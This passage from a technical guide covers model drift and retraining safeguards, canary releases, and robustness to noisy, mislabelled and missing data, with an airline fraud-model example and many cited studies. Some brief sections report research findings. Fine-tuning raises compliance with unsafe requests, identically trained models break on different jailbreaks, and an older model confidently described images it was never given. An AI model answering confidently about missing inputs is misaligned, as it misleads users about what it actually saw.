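The engineers should also plant some real drift, because a check that blocks every retraining would pass the corruption test. Planted drift is also useful for judging drift detectors. According to *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026), researchers often judge a detector by the accuracy of the model that depends on it, when they should measure whether it signals drift at the right time. That requires knowing when the drift began, which is rarely possible unless someone planted it.

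### The Retrain-Alert-Rollback scheme

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, combined such checks into one automatic procedure and tested it against simpler ones. At any moment the system can carry on, retrain, alert a human, or roll back. It retrains only if three conditions, called gates, hold together:

- **Drift:** a detector watching the model's errors reports a change.
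- **Labels:** the right answers are known for at least 70% of a planned training window of 2,700 cases, starting at the estimated onset of the drift.
- **Damage:** the current model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points from its level before the drift.

If the detector fires but there are too few labels or too little damage, the system raises an alert and keeps the current model. It can retrain once more labels arrive.

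A data-quality check runs alongside the gates and needs no labels. It flags an input if its average or spread is more than three standard deviations from its historical level, if too many values are missing, or if it is stuck at one value. It also measures how much each input jumps from one record to the next, because random values can have a normal average and spread without following a normal sequence. The model still makes predictions for flagged records, but the drift detector never receives them, because they would stay in its memory and keep causing false alarms after the feed had recovered.

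A newly trained model then goes through a two-stage canary release. In the first stage, it handles 20% of cases until 300 of those have labels. In the second, it handles all cases until 600 have labels, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. The system rolls back if the new model is less accurate than the old one by more than a set margin, if the data-quality check finds sustained corruption, or if the new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer. It also rolls back if the labels take too long to arrive.

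While labels are missing, the system rolls back because of large disagreement between the old and new models only if the new model also gives the same answer to everything and the old model's answers vary. Disagreement alone is not enough because, if the right answers have reversed, a correct new model will disagree with the outdated one on nearly every case.

After a rollback, the system blocks retraining for a period that depends on the cause. After corruption, it blocks all retraining for up to 5,000 cases, but lifts the block as soon as 200 cases in a row are clean. If the new model was not good enough, the block lasts 1,500 cases. The system can end this 1,500-case block early in an emergency, which requires a drop in accuracy far beyond the damage gate's threshold, available labels and clean data.

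### Deciding whether the new model is better

A model that avoids rollback still has to show that it is better than the old one. The test uses only the cases in the second stage where exactly one of the two models was right, since the others don't help to tell them apart:

z = (n01 − n10) / √(n01 + n10)

Here n01 is the number of cases that only the new model got right, and n10 is the number that only the old model got right. If the models were equally good, each of these cases would be like a coin toss, so z would usually be close to zero. The scheme promotes the new model if z is at least 1.

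Suppose only the new fraud model is right on 36 of the airline's 600 claims, and only the old one is right on 24. Then z = 12 / √60 ≈ 1.55, and the new model replaces the old one. If the counts are 33 and 27, z is 0.77 and the old model stays in use.

A threshold of 1 is lenient, since a new model that was no better than the old one would pass about one time in six. The usual scientific standard of 5% would require a z of about 1.64, which the first example would not reach. Even at the lenient threshold, small improvements are hard to detect. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of cases, 600 cases are enough to detect a true improvement of 2.4 percentage points four times out of five, but an improvement of one point would take about 3,400.

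Checking repeatedly while the canary runs makes false alarms more likely, because each check is another chance for random variation to push the result past the threshold. The scheme checks its rollback margin repeatedly to catch bad models sooner, but calculates z only once, at the end. Even a precise measurement covers only the canary period. Sadeghian and colleagues found that a more precise way of dividing traffic between the models did not improve results on their electricity data, and suggest that a few hundred cases may not represent the next 10,000.

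### How long one adaptation takes

At the paper's default settings, each label arrives 800 cases after the prediction. The time from the start of the drift to promotion is then:

| Step | Calculation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gather labels for retraining | 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 | 2,690 |
| First canary stage | 800 + 300 / 0.2 | 2,300 |
| Second canary stage | 800 + 600 | 1,400 |
| Total | | 6,390 |

The two canary stages together take 3,700 cases, more than gathering the labels takes. Drift detection runs during the first step and adds time only if it takes more than 2,690 cases.

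At 1,000 refund claims a day, the whole process would take the airline a little over six days, assuming it learns within a day whether a claim was fraudulent. The total includes the label delay three times, so if confirming fraud takes a month, the airline would spend at least three months just waiting for labels.

If the drift returns sooner than this, the system can't finish adapting to one change before the next arrives. In one test the right answers flipped back and forth every 2,253 cases, so conditions had reversed again before the system had enough labels to retrain. The scheme did worse than never retraining in 25 of 30 runs on that stream. The damage gate also failed there, because its baseline period included earlier reversals and its estimate of the model's previous accuracy was off by 31 percentage points.

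### Results on 13 data streams

Sadeghian and colleagues compared the scheme with six alternatives on 13 data streams. Eight were real, including electricity prices, weather, flights and insect sensor readings, and the researchers made the other five by adding drift or corruption to real data. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. The researchers measured the retraining penalty in wrong predictions, so a penalty of 1 means that retraining once counts the same as one wrong prediction.

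The scheme did not dominate, as they had predicted it would. At a cost of 1, the best score on every stream went to one of two simple policies: retraining on a fixed schedule, or retraining whenever the detector fired and deploying the new model immediately. The full scheme beat detector-triggered retraining on only three streams. Its average rank among six policies was 3.65, against 1.77 for scheduled and 2.15 for detector-triggered retraining, but these differences were not statistically significant.

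The scheme also lost on the stream designed to show the value of rollback. That stream contained about 539,000 flight records in which the researchers had changed the units of some values and deleted others, subtly enough to get past the data-quality check.

| Policy | Score at a retraining cost of 1 |
|---|---|
| Retrain when the detector fires | 327,337 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 324,879 |
| Retrain when the detector fires, with a canary | 319,573 |
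| Full scheme | 301,518 |
| Never retrain | 291,741 |

After the corruption began, rollbacks happened in 22 of the 30 runs, but they didn't prevent the loss. The full scheme was right about 56% of the time, compared with 61% for simple detector-triggered retraining. One reason is that the label gate allows retraining on as few as 1,890 labelled cases, while the simple policies used 2,700, and the type of model in this test needed a lot of data. On a version of the stream with more obvious corruption, switching to another type of model under the same policy raised accuracy by four points, which is about how far the full scheme trailed detector-triggered retraining there.

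The test's design probably also favoured retraining, because the corruption never ended and a model trained on corrupted records kept receiving the same kind of records. In the airline's case, though, the worst harm comes after someone repairs the feed. Another stream had temporary corruption followed by real drift. On that stream, the scheme beat detector-triggered retraining by 207 points out of about 31,000 with one type of model, but lost by 4,050 with the other.

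With retraining at a cost of 1, removing the canary from the scheme improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and did not change it on the other. This also removed all rollbacks, since they can only start during a canary. Adding a canary to detector-triggered retraining lowered the score on 11 streams. The canary rejected many models that would have been improvements, with up to 57 rollbacks per run on the forest data, and each rejection kept an outdated model in use for longer.

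### When caution pays

On four of the 13 streams, the cautious scheme beat scheduled retraining, detector-triggered retraining and never retraining when the penalty for each retraining fell within a clear range. The ranges were 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions per retraining, 146 to 1,706, 162 to 1,984, and 237 to 961. Below the range, frequent retraining did better, and above it, never retraining did. On the other nine streams, there was either no such range or none that held across all the runs.

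The airline can roughly estimate the cost of retraining relative to the cost of a mistake. If a wrong fraud decision costs €20 on average and a retraining costs €5,000 in computing and staff time, one retraining costs as much as 250 mistakes, which falls inside all four ranges. If retraining is fully automatic and costs €20, it costs as much as one mistake, and the results support frequent retraining.

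The interval between drifts also matters. The scheme did better than detector-triggered retraining on two of the three streams where it had time to adapt before the next drift, and on none of the four where it had too little time. This fits the calculation above, but seven streams is a small sample, and one of the two wins reversed with the other type of model.

A simpler rule is to multiply the accuracy lost by the number of cases expected before the next drift, and to retrain if the result exceeds the cost of retraining. For example, a loss of five percentage points over 3,000 cases means 150 extra mistakes, so retraining is worthwhile if its cost is equivalent to fewer than 150 mistakes. At costs of up to 10, this rule did better than the full scheme on 10 of the 13 streams. At a cost of 100, the full scheme did better on five.

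The scheme did avoid many unnecessary retrainings. On a stream with one sudden planted drift, it retrained twice per run before the planted drift began, while detector-triggered retraining did so 17 times. Some of those 17 may have been justified, since the underlying data already contained drift.

A separate waiting rule for corruption can also help, though it showed no benefit in its first test. The researchers then built a stream in which real drift began 500 cases after a corruption ended. In all 30 runs, a fixed wait of 5,000 cases blocked retraining through the start of the drift, while the scheme with the separate rule lifted its block in time. That scheme finished with 67% accuracy, compared with 62% for the fixed wait. Because the researchers designed the stream to cause this problem, the result shows that it can occur but not how often.

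The score counts all mistakes equally. An airline may accept somewhat lower average accuracy to avoid wrongly blocking thousands of refunds in an afternoon. But the canary did not reliably limit such failures in these tests either, since adding it to detector-triggered retraining reduced the worst temporary drop in accuracy on only 6 of the 13 streams.

Each setting should be tested before it is copied. Sending 10% of traffic to the canary instead of 20% raised the score by 12,384 on one stream and lowered it by 2,945 on another.

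### Retraining language models

These experiments used tabular data with one right answer per case. A language model that answers customers rarely gets such labels, so a canary has to rely on graded samples, checks of the agent's actions, or user reactions, which were misleading in the GPT-4o case. Retrained language models also differ in ways that an overall score doesn't show.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained an older language model, RoBERTa-large, five times on each of 13 tasks, changing only the random seed. On one set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed at about 85%, but two models gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average. On a task with little training data, they differed on 28%. A customer who asks the same question before and after a retraining may therefore get a different answer even if the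 airline's policy, data and code are unchanged.

The same happens with *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, with ten random seeds for each of five small model sizes. Accuracy was similar across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, and both had sudden jumps in error during training. An engineer who trains only one model cannot tell from its final score whether it is typical, so a sudden jump in error is a good reason to run the training again.

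A company that rents its model gets these changes whenever the provider releases a new version. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. When the model changed from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, it lost 4.8% of earlier capabilities with a simple prompt and 11.5% with one that included a detailed scoring guide. The airline should therefore test a new version with its own prompts.

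Retraining can change a model's safety behaviour even when the new data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) gave two small models further training on ordinary questions and answers, then sent them 440 unsafe requests. All the retrained models complied more often than the originals. In the most extreme case, two training runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed produced models that complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. Some of that gap comes from randomness in the answers, but a company that tested only one of these models could easily misjudge how safe its training process is.

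The order of the training data can matter too, and its effect may not show until the next round of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave copies of a small model different text at the end of pretraining, then the same instruction training. The copies scored within about one percentage point of each other on following instructions, general ability and refusing harmful requests. All of them then received the same further training to make their answers more helpful. The refusal rate fell by 32 points in the copy whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text and by 24 points in the copy whose pretraining ended with text about safety.

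In a second experiment, two copies of a model were trained on the same web and safety texts in opposite orders. During later training, the copy trained on the safety text last lost 3 points on a test of harmful requests, while the copy trained on it first lost 13. The safety text also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The effect of the order nearly disappeared when the final text was only about 0.01% of all the training text, so a small late addition to a very large model's pretraining may make little difference. Still, two models that pass the same tests may respond differently to the same retraining, so the airline should repeat its safety tests after each round.

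Records of the data, code and seed may not be enough to recreate a model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) repeated a pretraining run with the same seed, code and data, and the new model differed from the original in which harmful requests it refused. A team that may want to return to a particular model should therefore store the weights themselves.

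## Noisy data

*Noise* is random error in values that are present. For example, a photograph is out of focus, a customer types "refnud", a scale reads half a kilogram too high, or an employee marks an honest claim as fraud. (Later sections cover missing values and wrong replies from tools.) Noise varies from one record to the next, unlike the broken feed in the retraining example, which entered the same false zero every time. Random errors partly cancel out in an average, but not in a single decision. If the airline charges for bags over 23 kg and its scales are off by up to half a kilogram either way, the average recorded weight will be about right, but some passengers with a 22.8 kg bag will have to pay.

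### The severity ladder

A tester can measure the effect of noise with a *severity ladder*. She chooses a corruption that is likely to occur in use, applies it at several increasing strengths to the same inputs so that only the noise differs, and plots performance against strength. Kitware's guide *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* recommends this as a cheap way to find where performance breaks down. The company has an open-source toolkit for adding blur, haze and sensor noise to images.

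The classic example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 corruptions, including blur, snow and fog, at five strengths each to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of a reference model, the older classifier AlexNet:

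CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_ref(s, c)

Here E(s, c) is the model's error rate on corruption c at strength s, E_ref(s, c) is the reference model's, and both sums run over the five strengths. The average of CE over all 15 corruptions is the *mean corruption error*. A relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean images from every term, so it measures how much the model deteriorates on corrupted images.

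Suppose the airline is choosing between two models that read photographed receipts. Both misread 10% of clear photos.

| Strength of blur | Errors of model A | Errors of model B | Errors of reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| 1 | 12% | 16% | 20% |
| 2 | 14% | 19% | 30% |
| 3 | 18% | 22% | 40% |
| 4 | 26% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 28% | 60% |
| Corruption error | 120/200 = 60% | 110/200 = 55% | 100% |
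| Relative corruption error | 70/125 = 56% | 60/125 = 48% | 100% |

Model B scores better on both measures, but only because model A does so badly at the highest strength. A makes fewer mistakes at the first three strengths, so the airline should choose A if most customers send photos that are only slightly blurred. The formula weights every strength equally, so the airline needs to look at the whole curve and consider how often each level of blur occurs.

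Hendrycks and Dietterich found similar cases among real models. ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-161 both misclassified 22.9% of clean images, but their mean corruption errors were 68.2% and 66.4%. DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mean corruption error (73.4% against 76.7%). ResNet-50's relative score was 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%, although its error rate on clean images was little more than half of AlexNet's. ResNet-50 therefore did better than AlexNet under noise because it was more accurate in general.

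### What to measure besides accuracy

Many classifiers give a confidence score with each answer. If confidence falls as errors rise, the airline can send doubtful receipts to staff. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time on clear photos, with an average confidence of 91%. At the fourth strength of blur, it is right 74% of the time, but its average confidence is still 89%. Because its confidence barely falls, a rule that sends low-confidence receipts to staff would probably miss most of the extra mistakes.

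The tester can also count how often the answer flips between nearly identical inputs. This needs no labels, since it only compares the model's answers with each other. Hendrycks and Dietterich made sequences of images that change gradually. In the sequences where the picture's size changed, the classifier ResNet-18 gave a different answer from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time.

For a language model, the tester first has to measure how often its answers change without noise. Hu, Segura and colleagues did this for five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026). They asked each clean question twice with random word choice switched off, and 7.5% of the answers still changed because of small differences in the computation. A 9% change rate under noise would be only slightly above that baseline.

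Finally, the tester should look for a sudden drop in accuracy. When Hu and colleagues added typing errors to an increasing share of words, accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words had an error and then fell steeply. When every word had one, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 30 to 40 points lower. Errors also did more damage when they were concentrated in fewer words, with three errors in each of 20% of the words doing about twice as much damage as one error in each of 50%.

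### Images

An image corruption that looks mild to a person can harm a model's accuracy more than one that looks severe, though testers who use severity ladders usually assume that images that look worse are also harder for the model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models that answer questions about images, using 133 combinations of corruption and strength. On one test, a strong change in brightness lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points on average, while a mild blur like frosted glass lowered it by 8.1. The mild version of this blur sometimes did more harm than the stronger ones. Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, and the worst corruptions, which resampled or warped the image, lowered it by up to 34. A tester who runs only the highest strength, or who judges strength by eye, could miss the most harmful settings.

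The researchers suggest that these models are sensitive to distorted shapes because they process an image in small patches, and warping changes what each patch contains. For the airline, a software update that resizes uploaded photos could therefore do more harm than bad lighting in customers' photos.

Saxena and colleagues also ran every test with the image removed. On MMBench, which depends heavily on the images, having the image raised accuracy by 46.7 points on average. On MMMU-Pro, which tests reasoning across many subjects, it added only 11.9 points. One small Qwen model gained just 7.1 points from the images in MMMU-Pro, and on average it did slightly better when they were corrupted. The model was hardly using the images, so the drop in accuracy alone would make it look very robust. Dividing the drop by the gain from having the image gives a fairer comparison.

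### Typing errors in prompts

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several open models by changing the wording or format of questions without changing the right answer. On six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful word-level change, such as typos or wrongly split words, lowered scores by an average of 6.5% for Claude and 9.3% for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. A single kind of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases, but each test ran only once, so some of these ranking changes may be due to chance.

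The measured effect of noise also depends on the test. *LANTERN* (2026) found that typing errors steadily lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but had no clear effect on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured much larger losses in mathematics. When they swapped two neighbouring letters or digits in 10% of the words, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 84.5% to 56.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, and from 97% to 82% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Adding "um" or "you know" made almost no difference.

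Both studies trace much of the damage to *tokens*, the words and word fragments in which a language model receives text. "Refund" may be a single familiar token, while "refnud" breaks into several unusual pieces. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy fell less when more of a question's original tokens remained, with a correlation of 0.79. The number of changed characters predicted the drop less well. With about 16% of characters changed, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, but swapping or doubling them lowered it by only 2.4.

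Swapped letters were fairly harmless in Hu and colleagues' study but were the most damaging typing error for mathematics in Zhu and colleagues' study. This is probably partly because only Hu and colleagues protected the numbers in each question. In the Zhu study, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when a swap hit a number, compared with 33% otherwise. Some of the measured loss comes from changed questions, because a problem with 84 apples instead of 48 has a different right answer, and a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. The airline should test wrong digits separately. If a customer mistypes a booking number, the agent can't work out the right one and should ask her to confirm it.

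The studies' results also conflict on whether extra reasoning helps. Hu and colleagues found that randomly replaced letters lowered the open model Qwen3-8B's score by 7.3 points without reasoning and not at all with it. Zhu and colleagues found that mistyped keys lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. However, the first result comes from only 164 questions. The second comes from 400, and GPT-5.4's two settings differed by only 23 correct answers under noise. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. The airline would have to test its own model at the reasoning setting it uses.

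Averaging results across languages can hide large differences between them. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated typing errors on the keyboards of 12 languages. With errors in 10% of words, the average score of Google's Gemma models fell by 11.9% in Russian, 10.6% in Bengali and 2.8% in French, but rose slightly in English.

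Correcting the text first can lower accuracy. Zhu and colleagues asked a model to repair each prompt before answering it. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the answer depended on. A spell-checker recovered some of the accuracy lost to mistyped keys but reduced accuracy further when letters were swapped, because it sometimes chose the wrong word. An airline that adds a correction step should test it on clean messages as well.

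### Speech

Engineers usually measure transcription errors with the *word error rate*, which, as Pulikodan, K and colleagues explain in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025), counts inserted, deleted and substituted words. The total is divided by the number of words the person said:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate gives every word the same weight. If a customer says "um, I did not board the flight", losing "um" and losing "not" each count as one deletion, but only losing "not" changes the refund decision. This may be one reason the tolerable error rate varies so much. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) cites estimates of 5% to 34% for question answering, a range too wide to use as a limit.

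The effect of noisy data also depends on the task. *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process spoken Persian, found that worse transcription steadily led to worse answers when the task was to pass on what someone had said, but made little difference to multiple-choice reasoning.

Some dictation tools now use a language model to tidy what the user said, which adds another source of error. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, typing errors lowered scores by 3.0% on average, a casual spoken style by 7.4%, and condensing the spoken question into brief written form by 24.1%. Some condensed questions had lost information, but scores still fell by 14.9% on those that a second model rated as equivalent to the originals. Removing only the "ums" from the spoken version didn't help. The spoken versions were written questions reworded by a model, with no audio, so the experiments don't cover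 misheard words. To test those, the airline would need recordings of real callers.

### Irrelevant and garbled documents

The airline's document search may also return irrelevant passages. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested this problem by adding zero, two, four, six or eight irrelevant passages to the five retrieved for each question. It compared two methods of picking out the useful evidence before answering, using a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The older method got considerably worse as irrelevant passages were added. The new one got only slightly worse, and with eight irrelevant passages it still did better than the older method with none.

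*ReFilter* (2026) instead replaced 33% or 66% of the retrieved text with irrelevant text from medical articles. Replacement can remove the passage that contains the answer, so a drop in accuracy may come from missing evidence rather than distraction. Adding passages keeps the evidence but makes the prompt longer. Medical text is also easy to tell apart from a refund policy, so a more realistic test for the airline would add last year's refund rules or the rules for a different type of ticket.

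Garbled text lowers accuracy mainly when the damage falls on the text needed to answer the question. Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in mathematics problems that contained irrelevant sentences. Accuracy fell by 21 points when they damaged the relevant text, but by only 2.5 points when they did the same amount of damage to an irrelevant sentence. If the airline garbles its policy documents at random, most of the damage will fall on sentences irrelevant to the question, and the agent will look robust. The tester should therefore also damage the sentence that states the refund deadline.

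Scanning errors may be less harmful than typing errors. When 20% of the words contained letter confusions typical of scanned text, the open model Llama-3.3-70B solved 93% of mathematics problems, compared with 95% on clean text. This test had only 100 questions.

### Wrong labels

*Label noise* means wrong labels in the data used to train or test a model. To measure its effect on training, engineers flip a share of the training labels (perhaps 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%), retrain the model several times at each level, and test every resulting model on data whose labels people have checked.

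If each yes-or-no label flips with probability ρ, independently of everything else, the model learns from

P(Y′ = 1 | X) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) P(Y = 1 | X)

where Y is the true label and Y′ the recorded one. As long as ρ is below one half, a more suspicious claim still looks more suspicious, so a fraud model with enough data can still rank claims correctly. Its probabilities move towards 50%, though. With ρ at 10%, a claim with a 90% chance of being fraudulent appears to have an 82% chance.

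Random label flips do more damage when one label is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 refund claims are fraudulent and 10% of all labels flip. Of the 1,160 claims now labelled as fraud, 980 are honest. A model trained on a limited number of such examples will have trouble learning what fraud looks like.

Real label errors are often systematic. If staff wrongly mark every claim from one airport as fraud, the model will learn to do the same, and more data of the same kind won't help. Engineers should therefore also flip labels within one group of claims.

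Errors in the test set distort every model's score. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, while a model that has learned the same mistakes can score 100%. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites an estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, including 6% in ImageNet's. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the full ImageNet set. But when the share of mislabelled images in the test was raised by 6 percentage points, ResNet-18 outscored the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. The larger models had learned more of the systematic errors in their training data.

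Tests of language models have the same problem. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical method from exam design to find suspicious questions. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong label or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Newer tests had copied many of these errors from older ones, along with the questions. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports that every public test reviewed, for tasks like extracting fields from a document, had substantial errors in its reference answers. The airline should therefore have people check its own test questions, starting with those where its best models' answers are marked wrong.

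Engineers can also add label noise to the results to see whether a ranking depends on a few wrong labels. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), researchers randomly flipped their automatic grader's verdicts 1,000 times, at rates based on its observed disagreements. The average correlation between the new and original rankings was between 0.93 and 0.98, depending on the assumed error rate. The researchers note that this test doesn't rule out systematic bias, such as a grader that favours one model's style.

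### Synthetic and natural noise

Nearly all these experiments use artificial noise, which may be a poor guide to what happens in use. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared image classifiers' robustness to artificial corruptions with their robustness to natural changes in photographs. Robustness to artificial corruptions was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural changes. Only training on more diverse data improved results on several kinds of natural change. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a model will cope with new conditions in general, though a blur test may still show how well it handles blur.

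Artificial tests can also be too pessimistic. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a criticism that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, because it treats every corruption as new to the model. A camera with a scratched lens produces the same flaw in every picture, so engineers could adapt the model to it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared real and simulated typing errors more directly. They inserted three kinds of errors into test questions: real typos from Wikipedia's edit history, their own simulated typos, and random edits made without regard to keyboard layout. The table shows the accuracy of one small Gemma model on mathematics problems in several languages.

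| Share of words with an error | Simulated typos | Wikipedia typos | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 46.9% |
| 40% | 42.7% | 36.2% | 26.0% |
| 70% | 38.8% | 16.4% | 12.0% |

At 10%, the simulated typos predicted the effect of the real ones almost exactly, while random edits exaggerated it. At higher rates, the simulation underestimated the damage, perhaps partly because some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning. The match at 10% was less close on some other tests, with a gap of 5.6 points on one set of multiple-choice questions. Simulating realistic typos at realistic rates therefore seems useful, but the airline should check the simulation against its own data.

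To check the ladder against real errors, the company could take several hundred real messages that contain errors, have staff write a clean version of each, and run both versions through the agent. If the ladder predicts a loss of two points at that error rate but the agent loses six on the real messages, the ladder leaves out a kind of error that customers make, such as typing the letter O for a zero in a booking code.

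## Incomplete data

An airline's agent may be able to work from a mistyped booking code, but if the customer leaves the code out, the agent first has to detect that it is missing. It can then estimate the value, ask for it, decline to answer, or stop and pass the case to staff. The right choice depends on which value is missing. An airline can safely estimate a bag's weight when it plans fuel, but it should never estimate the account number for a refund.

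Gaps are common even when each one is rare. Suppose a refund claim has 20 fields, and each is missing from 1% of claims independently of the others. The share of claims with at least one gap is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Suppose an airline trains a model on claims with 20 fields, and each field is missing from 1% of claims. If the gaps occur independently, discarding every incomplete claim before training would remove almost a fifth of the data. In practice, gaps often occur together. If all 20 fields come from one database that fails for 1% of claims, only 1% of claims are incomplete, but those have no data at all. A dashboard that tracks each field separately shows 1% missing in both cases, so the airline should also count the gaps in each claim.

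### Why values are missing

In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three cases of missing data by what causes a value to be missing. Let M be the pattern of gaps in a record, X_obs the observed values, and X_mis the missing values.

- **Missing completely at random:** P(M | X_obs, X_mis) = P(M). A hospital laboratory drops a tray of blood samples, and the lost results are no different from the rest.
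- **Missing at random, given what is observed:** P(M | X_obs, X_mis) = P(M | X_obs). Doctors order a cholesterol test more often for older patients, but among patients of the same age, those with high cholesterol are no more likely to have had the test.
- **Missing not at random:** M depends on X_mis even when X_obs is known. Loan applicants with low incomes are more likely to leave the income field blank than similar applicants with high incomes.

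The easiest test is to delete values at random, but this simulates only values that go missing by chance. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 earn €40,000 and 200 earn €15,000. A tester deletes 200 incomes at random and fills the gaps with the average of the rest, which is still about €35,000. About 40 low earners are now recorded as earning more than double their real income.

In real use, 200 applicants also leave the field blank, but 100 of them are low earners. The average recorded income rises to €36,875, and the bank overestimates the incomes of 100 low earners instead of 40. The random test had the right number of blank fields but revealed fewer than half of the serious errors.

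A better test is to delete mostly low incomes from complete records, at several rates. The bank can't tell from its own data which rate is realistic, because that depends on the missing incomes. It would have to get those another way, such as by asking a sample of the applicants for their payslips.

### The masking test

A *masking test* hides part of the input and measures how much worse the results get. The tester starts by hiding one field at a time. This shows which fields the model can't do without, but it underestimates the importance of fields that overlap. The airline's fraud model might receive both the booking date and the age of the booking in days. Hiding just one has little effect because the other carries the same information, so both look unimportant.

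The next step is to hide all the fields that come from the same source, since they will disappear together if it fails. *FORTE* (Thukral, 2026) describes a related procedure for finding *features* (model inputs) that a recommendation system no longer needs. It hides groups of features that each seemed unimportant alone. Removing any of three candidate groups appeared harmless on stored data and after retraining, but removing the largest failed a live A/B test. Hiding inputs in stored data can therefore miss harm that appears in use. The company chose to remove a group of 48 features, 43.2% of the model's total, and the A/B test showed no loss.

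Finally, the tester removes a whole sensor or type of input, such as every photo of a receipt. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that when OpenAI removed all the images from a set of questions about charts, its older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

One possible explanation is how models are trained. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that training data contain no examples with a missing image, and that a model that ignores the image can do almost as well in training as one that uses it. Across ten subject areas, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions. The Decoder reported that a small text-only model, trained on questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed, outscored leading image models and radiologists. As in the tests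 by Saxena and colleagues, a small drop in the score when the image is removed may only mean that the questions hardly require it, so the tester should also record whether the model reports that the image is missing.

### Filling in, marking or falling back

The three main ways to handle a missing value are to fill it in (*imputation*), to flag it as missing in the model's input, and to switch to a simpler model that doesn't use the field.

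Suppose 5% of the bank's high earners and 20% of its low earners fail to repay, and a fault in the online form erases every applicant's income. The table compares the methods' predictions for these applicants, assuming that income is the only useful field and that the bank trained its models before the fault.

| | Applicants leave the field blank | A fault erases the field for everyone |
|---|---|---|
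| Share who actually fail to repay | 12.5% | 8% |
| Fill in the average income | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Mark the income as missing | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Use a model without income | 8% | 8% |

Marking missing values works best as long as the reason for the gaps stays the same, because the model learns that people who leave the field blank are riskier. If the form breaks and the field is blank for everyone, the model treats everyone as riskier. The simpler model, which doesn't use the field, is the right choice in that case, so it makes a good fallback when a source fails. But covering every combination of 20 fields would take over a million models, so it makes sense to build fallbacks only for sources that may fail.

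Filling in the average does badly in both columns. Estimating income from the applicant's occupation and other fields is better, and can work well when values are missing at random given what is observed. The estimates would still be too high on average if people with unusually low pay for their occupation leave the income field blank. A single estimate also doesn't show how uncertain it is. The bank can instead try several plausible incomes and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the bank should ask the applicant for their income.

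### Default values that look like data

Some software fills gaps even though nobody decided it should, as the broken feed did when it entered zero for the age of a booking. A missing date may become 1 January 1970. A zero for the number of missed loan payments is much more dangerous than an easily caught, impossible value such as a blood pressure of zero, because it is both common and the best possible value. If the bank's request to a credit agency fails and the software enters zero, every applicant appears to have a perfect record, and the model approves risky loans without any error message.

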